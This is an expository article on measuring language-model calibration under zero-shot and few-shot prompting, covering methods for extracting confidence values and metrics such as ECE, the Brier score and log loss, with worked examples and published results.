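# Measuring the Calibration of Language Models Under Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Prompting

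## What calibration means, and what zero-shot and few-shot prompting are

A language model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right. Confidence is a number between 0 and 1 used as the model's probability that its answer is correct. A calibrated model that answers a thousand questions with a confidence of 0.8 gets about 800 of them right. A model that gets only 600 right is overconfident, and one that gets 950 right is underconfident.

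Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* discusses calibration in terms of weather forecasting. Of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance, 30% happen in the long run. A language model differs from such a forecaster in that its user can change its probabilities without retraining it, by changing the text before the question. A calibration figure therefore describes a model together with a prompt and a set of questions, and the same model can do well with one prompt and badly with another.

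### From text to probabilities

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. It does this in two steps. The last layer of the network produces a raw score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary (about 50,000 tokens for GPT-3, the model that OpenAI presented in 2020). The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities:

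pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. The probability of one token relative to another depends only on the difference between their logits. A token whose logit is 1.39 higher than another's is about four times as probable, because exp(1.39) is about 4.

To use such a model as a classifier, a researcher picks one word for each class and compares the probabilities of those words as the next token. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) did this with GPT-3 on film reviews, using "Positive" and "Negative" as the label words. Suppose "Positive" gets a probability of 0.56 and "Negative" 0.14, with the other 0.30 spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Rescaling the two label probabilities so that they add to 1 gives 0.80 and 0.20. The model's answer is "Positive", with a confidence of 0.80.

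### Zero-shot and few-shot prompts

Zero-shot prompting means asking for an answer with instructions only. Here is a zero-shot prompt for a one-word review, adapted from Zhao and colleagues' example by adding an instruction:

```
Decide whether the review is Positive or Negative.

Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

Few-shot prompting puts a small number k of solved examples, or shots, before the question. With k = 2 the prompt becomes:

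```
Decide whether the review is Positive or Negative.

Input: Subpar acting.
Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film.
Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing.
Sentiment:
```

Both prompts stop at the same place, and the researcher reads the probabilities of the same two options for the next token. The model's weights are identical in both cases, so any change in the answer or the confidence comes from the four added lines.

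These terms go back to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3. Brown, Mann and colleagues used "in-context learning" to mean adapting to a task from an instruction or examples in the prompt, without updating the weights. They left open whether the model learns a new task this way or recognises one it met in training. Their few-shot prompts typically contained 10 to 100 examples, as many as fitted into a window of 2,048 tokens. Later calibration work used fewer examples; Zhao and colleagues mostly compared 0, 1, 4 and 8. "Few-shot" without a number can therefore refer to very different prompts.

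Examples usually improve accuracy. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% few-shot. Part of such a gain may not reflect knowledge. Brown and colleagues point out that an instruction alone can leave the expected format unclear, even to a person, and they call the zero-shot setting "unfairly hard" in some cases. An example shows which label words to use and where the answer goes, but the model may also tend to repeat the example's label. Either effect can change the model's probabilities, so confidence and accuracy may not rise by the same amount.

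### Base models, post-training and mixtures of experts

A base model is trained only to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant by training it further on instructions, dialogues or human preferences. *A Study on the Calibration of In-context Learning* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared the base model LLaMA with related models that had gone through instruction tuning (Alpaca), dialogue tuning (Vicuna) or preference tuning (LLaMA2-Chat).

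The distinction between base models and assistants matters for any comparison of prompts. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that training on human feedback particularly strengthens zero-shot ability. A base model often needs examples to identify the task, while an assistant may need only the instruction. Adding two examples to a zero-shot prompt is therefore a different intervention for each kind of model.

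A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token through only a few of them. Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, has 128 experts in each MoE layer and uses 8 per token, so each token uses about 3 billion of the model's 30 billion parameters. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) describes MoE as the dominant architecture for frontier models. Calibration results from older models, which use every parameter for every token, may or may not carry over to MoE models.

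### The formal definition

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the definition that most later work on neural networks repeats. A model is perfectly calibrated if

P(correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

A perfectly calibrated model correctly answers a share p of the questions on which its confidence is p. Similarly, if the weather forecaster is perfectly calibrated, it rains on 80% of the days for which she announces an 80% chance of rain.

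Calibration is defined over groups of answers, so one dry day after an 80% forecast doesn't show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated. Even a hundred days leave room for chance. If each of 100 independent days really has an 80% chance of rain, the number of rainy days has a standard deviation of 4, so anything from about 72 to 88 is unremarkable. Similarly, a calibration gap of a few percentage points on a hundred questions may be noise.

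The probability in the formula is also taken over a particular population of questions, and averaging can hide errors that cancel. For example, a model might answer equal numbers of history and arithmetic questions, always with a confidence of 0.8, and get 95% of the history questions and 65% of the arithmetic questions right. It is perfectly calibrated on the mixture, where its accuracy is 80%, but it is underconfident by 15 points on history and overconfident by 15 points on arithmetic.

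Researchers can't check the formula exactly, because confidence is continuous and two answers rarely have the same value. Instead, they group answers with similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The most common summary, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average gap between the two, weighted by group size.

Everything so far concerns the top answer only. Zhang and colleagues call this "confidence calibration" and set beside it a stronger condition, "canonical calibration", which covers the whole distribution over answers. If the model outputs a vector of probabilities p, then among all questions with that same vector, each answer y must be the true one with frequency p(y):

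P(true answer = y | model's output = p) = p(y), for every y and every p.

A model that sorts news articles into World, Sports, Business and Technology might assign these categories probabilities of 0.60, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.05 on many articles. Top-answer calibration requires only that World be correct for 60% of those articles. If the other 40% all belong to Technology, the top answer is still calibrated, but someone who relied on the 0.30 for Business would be badly misled.

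Even with two labels, a classifier can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Suppose a sentiment classifier always has a confidence of 0.8 and chooses "Positive" and "Negative" equally often. Its "Positive" answers are right 70% of the time and its "Negative" answers 90%. Overall, 80% of its answers are right, so the top answer is calibrated, although the classifier leans towards "Positive". Zhang and colleagues estimate the weaker, top-answer condition, which needs far less data. The stronger one would require enough questions for every combination of probabilities that the model produces.

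### Accuracy and ranking are separate properties

A more accurate model can be worse calibrated. Guo and colleagues compared two image classifiers on the same data, a 5-layer network of an old design and a 110-layer one. The larger network made fewer mistakes, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, while the smaller network's confidence matched its accuracy. They suggest that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident in those classifications. In one training run, the error on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the quality of the probabilities got worse.

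Confidence can also change while accuracy stays fixed. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one fitted number, which makes the probabilities flatter or sharper but keeps their order. Classification accuracy therefore does not change, as *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) points out.

Another property is ranking, which is whether correct answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. A common measure is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Three invented models that each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly show how much ranking and calibration can differ.

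| Invented model | Confidence and correct answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 on all 100 questions, 70 correct | Yes | 0.50 |
| B | 0.99 on 70 questions, all correct; 0.95 on 30, none correct | No | 1.00 |
| C | 0.90 on 60 questions, 54 correct; 0.40 on 40, 16 correct | Yes | 0.79 |

Model A always reports its average accuracy, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for sorting answers, like a forecaster who announces the yearly average chance of rain every morning. Model B separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly, but anyone who trusted its 0.95 would be wrong every time. Model C is the useful one because it is calibrated and also sharper than A, meaning that its probabilities lie closer to 0 and 1. The textbook chapter *Calibration and Sharpness* gives the usual advice to prefer the sharper of two calibrated forecasts because it carries more information.

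Both properties matter when a system has to decide whether to answer. Guo and colleagues give the example of automated diagnosis, where a doctor should take over when the network's confidence is low. *Towards Universal Calibration for In-Context Classification* (Dhar, Sarawagi and Agarwal, 2026) adds the option of calling an external tool to verify the answer. Suppose a person's review costs 1 unit and an uncorrected mistake costs 10. Letting the model answer costs 10 × (1 − p) on average, so it should answer alone only when p is above 0.9. If answers with a stated confidence of 0.95 are right only 80% of the time, each one costs 2 units on average instead of the expected 0.5, which is more than the cost of review. Good ranking cannot fix this, because the rule compares p with a fixed number. Good calibration without ranking doesn't help much either, since the rule sends every one of model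 A's cases to a person.

### Other things that go by the name of calibration

Researchers also use "calibration" for the methods that correct a model's confidence, as *Calibration of Neural Networks* (2023) notes in a footnote. "Recalibration" is the clearer word for these methods. Two other uses of "calibration" are more confusing because they appear in papers about the same models and prompts.

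Zhao and colleagues use "contextual calibration" to mean removing a model's bias towards particular labels. They took the two film-review examples shown above and replaced the review to be judged with "N/A". An unbiased classifier would give both labels the same probability, but GPT-3 gave "Positive" 61.8%. Their method measures this bias on inputs without content and adjusts the label probabilities on real inputs to compensate, which raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. The aim is to make the model choose the right label more often. In one of their prompts, answering "Positive" only when its probability exceeded 0.68, instead of the usual 0.5, would have brought accuracy to 94%. Moving that threshold does not ensure that answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. Zhao and colleagues compare their goal to zeroing a weighing scale and say it is distinct from aligning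 confidence with accuracy. Removing the bias might also improve that alignment, but a gain in accuracy is not evidence that it has.

In model compression, "calibration data" means a small sample of text used to decide how to shrink a model. Engineers shrink models by pruning, which removes weights or whole experts, or by quantization, which stores weights at lower precision. Many methods run the sample through the model, record the activations in each layer, and choose compressed weights that keep each layer's output on that sample close to the original. Williams and Aletras (2023), in *On the Impact of Calibration Data in Post-training Quantization and Pruning*, give the usual size as 128 examples of 2,048 tokens each. The examples have no labels, and the methods don't compare the model's confidence with any outcome. The choice of sample still affects accuracy. When Williams and Aletras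 pruned one 7-billion-parameter model with ten different samples from the same source, its score on a test of textual inference ranged from 52.7% to 61.7%.

Research on model compression and research on confidence calibration use almost the same vocabulary. Williams and Aletras evaluate their compressed models on zero-shot tasks, and the "post-training" in their title refers to compressing a finished model without retraining it, not to turning a base model into an assistant. Work on mixture-of-experts models also commonly uses "calibration" in the compression sense. Salim, Wu and colleagues (2026) study which texts are best for deciding which experts to remove from gpt-oss-20b, an OpenAI model, in *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning*. They found that English text alone served well for seven languages, which is useful for compressing that model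 but doesn't show whether its confidence can be trusted.

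## How a confidence value is obtained from a model

Researchers obtain a confidence value by reading the probabilities that a model assigns to tokens, by asking the model to state its confidence, or by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. These methods require different levels of access to the model and can give very different values for the same answer.

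### Reading the probabilities of answer tokens

When the answer is a single token, such as the letter of an option, the researcher needs only the next-token probabilities at the point where the answer goes. The raw label probability is the probability of that token out of the whole vocabulary. The renormalized label probability divides it by the total for all the allowed labels:

renormalized p(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

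The film-review classifier described earlier used the renormalized version. The choice matters most when the labels hold little of the probability. In this invented four-option question, the letters hold only 0.40:

| Next token | Raw probability | Renormalized |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.24 | 0.600 |
| B | 0.08 | 0.200 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.03 | 0.075 |
| Anything else | 0.60 | excluded |

The other 0.60 of the probability goes to tokens such as "The" or a line break, which would begin a differently worded reply. The model's answer is A whether or not the probabilities are renormalized, but its confidence rises from 0.24 to 0.60 when the raw value is divided by the 0.40 assigned to the answer options. If the model gets 60% of such questions right, the renormalized value is calibrated and the raw one is underconfident by 36 percentage points.

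Renormalizing can also change which of two answers has the higher confidence. Suppose that on another question the answer letters have a total probability of 0.95, and the top letter has 0.45. Its raw confidence of 0.45 is higher than the 0.24 above, but its renormalized confidence is 0.47, which is lower than 0.60. Renormalizing can therefore change AUROC as well as ECE.

The raw probability of an answer letter depends partly on how likely the model is to reply with a bare letter at all. If adding two solved examples to the prompt raised the letters' total probability from 0.40 to 1 without changing the model's relative preference among them, raw confidence in A would rise from 0.24 to 0.60. Renormalizing the letters' probabilities to sum to 1 removes this effect, but the result becomes doubtful when their original total is very small, such as 0.01, because the model would hardly ever produce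 any of those letters.

Many labels span several tokens, and some share a first token. Dhar and colleagues handle this with a tree, illustrated with the labels card_arrived, card_declined, card_in_transit and cash_transferred. At the root, the only valid tokens are "card" and "cash", so the softmax covers just those two. It might give them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The researcher then appends "card" to the prompt and runs the model again to compare "_arrived", "_declined" and "_in", which might get 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Only "_transit" can follow "_in", so it gets 1. The confidence in card_in_transit is therefore 0.9 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.18, and the confidences for the four labels add up to 1.

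Each fork requires another pass through the model. The tree also ignores how much total probability the model gives the allowed continuations. If "card" and "cash" are equally likely at the root, the card labels together receive half the probability, even when the model is unlikely to follow "card" with any of the three endings. The tree is impractical for open-ended questions because they have too many possible answers to list.

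For free text, the usual substitute is the probability of the whole sequence, which is the product of its token probabilities. This product shrinks with length. Fifty tokens with a probability of 0.95 each give 0.08, although the model was fairly sure of every one. Length normalization takes the geometric mean instead:

c = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

For the fifty tokens, this gives back 0.95. However, the geometric mean isn't the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason for it to match the frequency of correct answers. *CALIBER* (2026) makes the related objection that token probabilities in general concern the next token, not whether the answer is correct.

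Averaging token probabilities over a long response can also hide a low probability on the answer itself. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses the geometric mean over the generated response, and its prompt asks for a short explanation before the answer. If 99 explanation tokens each have a probability of 0.98 and the answer letter has 0.30, the mean is 0.97. Raising the letter's probability to 0.99 raises the mean only to 0.98.

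### Asking the model

P(True) works for answers of any length or wording. The researcher first obtains an answer, then puts the question and the answer into a new prompt, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of "True" as the next token. The method still needs token probabilities, and it also needs a second pass through the model. Its values may be inconsistent across answers. For example, a model could give 0.7 to option A and 0.6 to option B of a question with one right answer.

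Asking a model to state its confidence as a percentage requires access only to its text output. The prompt asks for an answer and a number from 0 to 100, and a script extracts both. The stated numbers tend to cluster near 100. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when the prompt simply asked for a percentage. The script can also fail to extract the number. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), a script could read the stated confidence of GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, on only 3 of 50 problems from AIME, a mathematics competition.

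A model's stated confidence also depends on things other than whether the answer is correct. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, gave five open models ready-made answers and let them write only the probability. On average, the models gave a correct answer just 0.056 more confidence than another model's wrong answer to the same question, and in 22% of pairs they gave it less. On TriviaQA, writing a correct answer in the data set's standard form instead of an accepted alternative raised confidence by 0.114.

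Where token probabilities are available, a researcher can use them to get a finer value than the stated number. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes stopping the model after it writes "0." and reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could come next. Each digit stands for the middle of its range, so 9 counts as 0.95. If 9 has a probability of 0.6, 8 has 0.3 and 5 has 0.1, the confidence is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.88.

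A confidence value can also come from the hedging words in a model's prose answer. A second model, the judge, turns phrases such as "I think" or "probably" into a number. Tao and colleagues used Llama 4 Maverick as the judge and gave it four scored examples, including "I think" followed by a definite answer, scored 0.8, and "I don't know", scored 0. They checked the judge on thirteen phrases from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", and its scores rose with the strength of the phrase. This shows that the judge orders the phrases sensibly, but not that a model that writes "probably" is right as often as the judge's number implies. They acknowledge that they tested the judge only on a small scale.

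### Counting agreement among samples

To measure confidence by agreement, the researcher asks the model the same question K times with random sampling switched on and calculates the share of responses that give the most common answer. If eight of ten responses give B, the confidence in B is 0.8. This method requires neither probabilities nor a statement of confidence from the model. Tao and colleagues also tried a variant in which they kept one original response and counted how many of ten further samples contradicted it.

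When confidence is measured as the agreement among sampled answers, someone has to decide which wordings of an open-ended answer mean the same thing. Agreement also depends on the sampling temperature, the number that divides the logits before each draw. Suppose only two answers are possible and the model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at a temperature of 1. About 80% of samples will then give the first answer, and at a temperature of 0.6 about 91% will. A more basic weakness is that a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a confidence of 1.

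In most of this literature, "self-consistency" means the share of samples that agree on an answer, but *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* uses it for the average confidence stated in the samples that gave the majority answer. Two papers can therefore report "self-consistency" results for different quantities.

### What closed models hide

Anyone with a model's weights can read every token probability, but a company that sells access through an interface decides which ones to return. Tao and colleagues give no token-probability results for Anthropic's Claude models or for OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini, and they note that the DeepSeek models did not provide valid token probabilities. When Dhar and colleagues used Google's interface for Gemini 2.5 Flash, it returned log-probabilities for at most 20 tokens. That was enough for their Gemini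 tests, which had two to five classes, but in a task with 60 classes most labels would have no value. A researcher would know only that each missing token was no more likely than the twentieth.

Some interfaces also don't return probabilities for text in the prompt. The researcher then can't insert an answer and measure the probability the model assigns to it, and can only score what the model generates.

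Sampling can estimate the missing probabilities, but the estimates are imprecise and take more computation. Dhar and colleagues imitated a closed model by drawing 20 labels per prediction and using their frequencies as probabilities. With 20 samples, an estimate of a true probability of 0.8 has a standard error of 0.09, so estimates of 0.7 and 0.9 are both common. Labels with several tokens need many samples at each point where the possible labels diverge. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) estimates that agreement methods take about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

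### The comparison by Tao and colleagues

Tao and colleagues made the broadest comparison of these methods, testing 80 open and closed models with 0.6 to 671 billion parameters. They used MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of about 12,000 questions in subjects from mathematics to law. Each model wrote one response per question, with a short analysis, an answer letter and a confidence from 0 to 100. The prompt also asked it to hedge in words if it was unsure. Tao and colleagues took all three confidence values from that one response: the length-normalized token probability, the stated percentage, and the judge's rating of the hedging with the stated number removed.

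Averaged over the models, hedging did best on both ECE, where lower is better, and AUROC, where higher is better. Tao and colleagues put the improvement over the second-best method at roughly 10%. The results for individual models in their appendix are less uniform:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE: token / stated / hedging | AUROC: token / stated / hedging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.248 | 0.579 / 0.663 / 0.356 | 0.570 / 0.526 / 0.763 |
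| Qwen3-32B | 0.697 | 0.149 / 0.228 / 0.218 | 0.688 / 0.689 / 0.705 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning | 0.841 | 0.042 / 0.099 / 0.092 | 0.791 / 0.733 / 0.726 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.791 | 0.074 / 0.176 / 0.166 | 0.684 / 0.748 / 0.748 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.782 | none / 0.119 / 0.118 | none / 0.755 / 0.747 |
| DeepSeek reasoner | 0.846 | none / 0.055 / 0.094 | none / 0.776 / 0.741 |

Hedging has by far its largest lead on the smallest model. Tao and colleagues found that this was because small models often ignored the required format or left out any sign of uncertainty. The judge tended to score these responses as highly uncertain, and many of them were wrong, so the score separated right from wrong answers partly by detecting failures to follow instructions. This is why Qwen3-0.6B, which is right a quarter of the time, had a higher AUROC than Qwen3-32B.

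This weakens the case for hedging more than the paper's summary suggests. Among the models with accuracy above 75%, hedging and stated percentages mostly have AUROC values within 0.04 of each other, and neither is consistently higher. Much of hedging's average advantage comes from weak models, where the artefact is strongest. Hedging may still be the better choice for a small model if the aim is only to catch bad responses, but checking the format might catch many of the same ones.

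On average, Tao and colleagues dropped 17% of responses because they could not extract an answer or a confidence value. Reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought first, often reached the length limit before they gave an answer. If they ran longest on the hardest questions, the figures for these models come from an easier set of questions.

Tao and colleagues also ran the agreement methods on the Qwen3 models. For Qwen3-32B without reasoning, comparing the original answer with ten more samples gave an ECE of 0.082 and an AUROC of 0.817, clearly better than all three single-response methods. For Qwen3-0.6B the AUROC was only 0.628.

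Other comparisons rank the methods differently. In *Influences on LLM Calibration*, Xia, Luz de Araujo and colleagues (2025) tested 12 open models on open-ended questions, using four prompt styles. No method was best in every case, and stated percentages did worst at every level of accuracy. They included the probability of the whole answer but left out hedging, so their results cover a different set of methods more than they contradict those of Tao and colleagues.

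### Reasoning models

For reasoning models, agreement loses some of its advantage. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, tested three open reasoning models on 17 tasks. They measured the stated percentage, averaged over the samples that gave the majority answer, as well as agreement and the plain average of the two. These are the AUROC values:

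| Subject area | Stated, 1 sample | Stated, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Both, 2 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 |
| Other science and technical subjects | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 |
| Humanities | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 |

Averaging the stated percentage and the agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either signal alone did with eight. Using fewer samples saves computation, since each could run to 60,000 tokens. Agreement did worse than the stated percentage on average, but better on law and AIME. Del and colleagues suggest it may do worse because the model already tries and discards several solutions in a long chain of thought, so further samples add less. Consistent with this, agreement was a weaker signal after long reasoning than after short reasoning in a test with one of the models.

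Del and colleagues report only AUROC, partly because agreement among K samples can take only a few values (with two samples, either 0.5 or 1). Their results show which signal best separates correct answers from incorrect ones, but not whether any signal's values can be used as probabilities.

Differences in accuracy can also distort comparisons of ECE between reasoning and ordinary models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models give every answer a confidence of 1, the more accurate one has the lower ECE. Yang, Zhang and colleagues compared models with and without reasoning using stated confidence, P(True) and agreement. When they matched the models for accuracy, the one that had looked better calibrated often no longer did. The Qwen3-32B figures above fit this pattern, since reasoning raised the model's accuracy by 14 points and lowered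 the ECE of its stated confidence by 13. A model whose stated confidence averaged about 93% in both modes would produce nearly the same numbers.

### The same answers under different prompts

The prompt can change which method looks better, even when the model and the answers stay the same. Kim and Kang had their five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, answer questions from four data sets, for 20 combinations of model and data set. They kept each answer, its stated confidence and its correctness label the same, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its length-normalized token probability. One version used only the question, and another used the full prompt that had produced the answer, including its request for a confidence value.

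Moving from the bare question to the full prompt raised the average token-based confidence from 0.149 to 0.732 and its AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757. The AUROC of the stated confidence stayed at 0.702, so stated confidence ranked answers better than token probability with the bare question and worse with the full prompt. The method with the better ECE changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only changes that Kim and Kang could distinguish from sampling noise. Most of the shift came from the wording of the instruction. Adding an instruction to give a short answer, with no mention of confidence, removed the stated confidence's lead in AUROC.

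The effect was smaller when the models saw a list of options and replied with a letter. In that format, the method with the better AUROC never changed, though Qwen3.5-9B's ECE still changed a lot. Kim and Kang did not test closed models or reasoning before the answer. For a system that decides whether to give its own answer, they recommend reading the token probability under the prompt that produced the answer and setting any threshold under that same prompt.

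A calibration result therefore depends on the extraction method as well as the model, the prompt and the questions. An ECE of 0.07 for GPT-4.1 on MMLU-Pro is incomplete without the extraction method, because the same responses give an ECE of 0.18 when confidence is taken from the percentages the model states.

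## The metrics and what each one misses

Every calibration metric for answers that are right or wrong uses a confidence for each answer and a 1 or 0 for whether the answer was correct. The confidence can come from any of the methods described above or, in a mixture-of-experts model, from a signal in the router. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) point out in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that most benchmarks already supply both values, but they found no calibration figures in the public reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

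An invented set of 100 answers shows most of the differences between the metrics. A model gives 60 answers with a confidence of 0.95 and gets 48 right. It gives the other 40 with a confidence of 0.65 and gets 26 right, so its overall accuracy is 74%. The answers at 0.65 are calibrated, since 26 out of 40 is 65%, but only 80% of the answers at 0.95 are correct.

### Expected calibration error and reliability diagrams

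ECE compares accuracy with average confidence in groups of answers, or bins. For N answers in M bins, with acc(Bₘ) and conf(Bₘ) as the accuracy and average confidence of bin Bₘ, the formula is:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

With ten bins of equal width, the example fills only two of them:

ECE = 0.60 × |0.80 − 0.95| + 0.40 × |0.65 − 0.65| = 0.09

On average, then, confidence is 9 percentage points away from accuracy.

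A reliability diagram plots the same bins, with confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, an overconfident model's lie below it, and an underconfident model's lie above it. The example has one point on the diagonal, at (0.65, 0.65), and one below it, at (0.95, 0.80). Guo and colleagues warn that these diagrams don't show how many answers each bin holds, so a bin with three answers looks as important as one with three thousand. For this reason, they print a histogram of the confidence values above the diagram.

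### Maximum and root-mean-square error

Maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. However, a single answer can change it sharply. One more wrong answer with a confidence of 0.35 would raise the maximum error to 0.35 and leave ECE at 0.09.

Root-mean-square calibration error squares the gaps before averaging them and then takes the square root:

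RMS error = √( Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) × (acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ))² )

In the example, the RMS error is √(0.60 × 0.15²), or 0.116. Squaring gives large gaps more influence. In *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, Nixon, Dusenberry and colleagues (2019) recommend squared gaps over absolute ones because they report that squared gaps work better as a target for tuning recalibration methods and make different versions of the metric agree more closely on how to rank models. With the same bins, the RMS error is never smaller than ECE and never larger than the maximum error. An RMS error of 0.12 in one paper may therefore describe a model no worse calibrated than one with an ECE of 0.09 in another. Some papers label both quantities simply "calibration error".

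### The direction of the error

ECE uses absolute values, so it does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a signed calibration gap, which is average confidence minus accuracy. A positive gap means overconfidence, and in the example the gap is 0.83 − 0.74 = +0.09.

The signed gap equals ECE here only because no bin is underconfident. If 35 of the 40 answers at 0.65 confidence had been correct instead of 26, that bin would have been underconfident by 22.5 points. ECE would have doubled to 0.18, and the signed gap would have fallen to zero because average confidence and accuracy would both be 0.83.

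ConfidenceBench shows why the sign is worth reporting. It contains 200 private multiple-choice questions of four kinds, including "unknowable" ones such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial puzzles and on recalling exact words from books. Someone who relied on Claude's confidence would send too many answers for review, while someone who relied on Gemini's would let too many mistakes through.

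### The Brier score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between each answer's confidence p and its outcome y:

Brier = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

It uses individual answers and needs no bins. In the example:

(48 × 0.05² + 12 × 0.95² + 26 × 0.35² + 14 × 0.65²) / 100 = 0.2005

The twelve wrong answers at 0.95 contribute more than half of the total.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by reporting the true probability. Suppose an answer is correct with probability q and the model reports p. The expected squared error is

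q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on p, so the score is lowest when p equals q. The expected absolute error, q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p, is instead lowest at p = 1 whenever q is above one half, so it would reward a model for reporting a probability of 1 whenever its actual estimate is above one half.

A low Brier score can come from good calibration, from good separation of right and wrong answers, or from high accuracy. When all answers in a group have the same confidence, the score splits exactly into three terms, where ȳ is the overall accuracy:

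Brier = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N)(conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ))² − Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N)(acc(Bₘ) − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

- **Reliability** is the squared RMS calibration error: 0.60 × 0.15² = 0.0135.
- **Resolution** measures how far the groups' accuracies differ from the overall accuracy: 0.60 × 0.06² + 0.40 × 0.09² = 0.0054. It lowers the score.
- **Uncertainty** depends only on the overall accuracy: 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.1924.

Together these give 0.0135 − 0.0054 + 0.1924 = 0.2005. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) instead splits the score into calibration plus refinement, a decomposition that exists for every strictly proper scoring rule. Refinement is uncertainty minus resolution, or 0.1870 here. If the confidence values are continuous, a researcher has to group or smooth them to estimate the separate terms, so either split brings back the choice of bins that the total score avoids.

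Suppose the model instead reports 0.74 for every answer. Its ECE is zero and its Brier score improves to 0.1924, even though its confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The information in the original confidence values lowered the Brier score by 0.0054, but their miscalibration raised it by 0.0135. Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and keeping 0.65 removes the miscalibration and preserves the information, giving a Brier score of 0.1870.

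This decomposition matters for interpreting ConfidenceBench, in which ffrench-Constant and colleagues rank 15 models by Brier score and call the lowest scorers the best calibrated. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103 with an accuracy of 82.7%, and a human volunteer scored 0.105 with an accuracy of 70.5%. If each had reported their average accuracy as their confidence on every question, the model would have scored about 0.143 and the volunteer 0.208. The volunteer's actual confidence values improved on that baseline by 0.103, and the model's by only 0.040. The volunteer made up for lower accuracy with more informative confidence values, so the Brier score alone can't show which was better calibrated.

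The benchmark's guessing baseline also needs careful interpretation. Someone who guesses on four-option questions and reports 25% confidence gets an expected Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. But a model that answers half the questions correctly and always reports 50% confidence would also do worse, scoring 0.25, despite being perfectly calibrated. A model can do worse than the guesser because its accuracy is middling and its confidence poorly separates right answers from wrong ones.

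### Log loss

Log loss is another proper scoring rule. For confidence in a single answer, it is

Log loss = −(1/N) × Σᵢ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

The example's log loss is 0.643, worse than the 0.573 from always reporting 0.74. In practice, log loss differs from the Brier score in how heavily it penalizes confident mistakes. The penalty for a wrong answer is 3.0 at a confidence of 0.95, 6.9 at 0.999 and infinite at 1, while the Brier penalties are 0.90, 0.998 and 1. Models' stated confidence is often 100%, so a researcher has to cap the values, perhaps at 0.999, and the choice of cap can determine the result.

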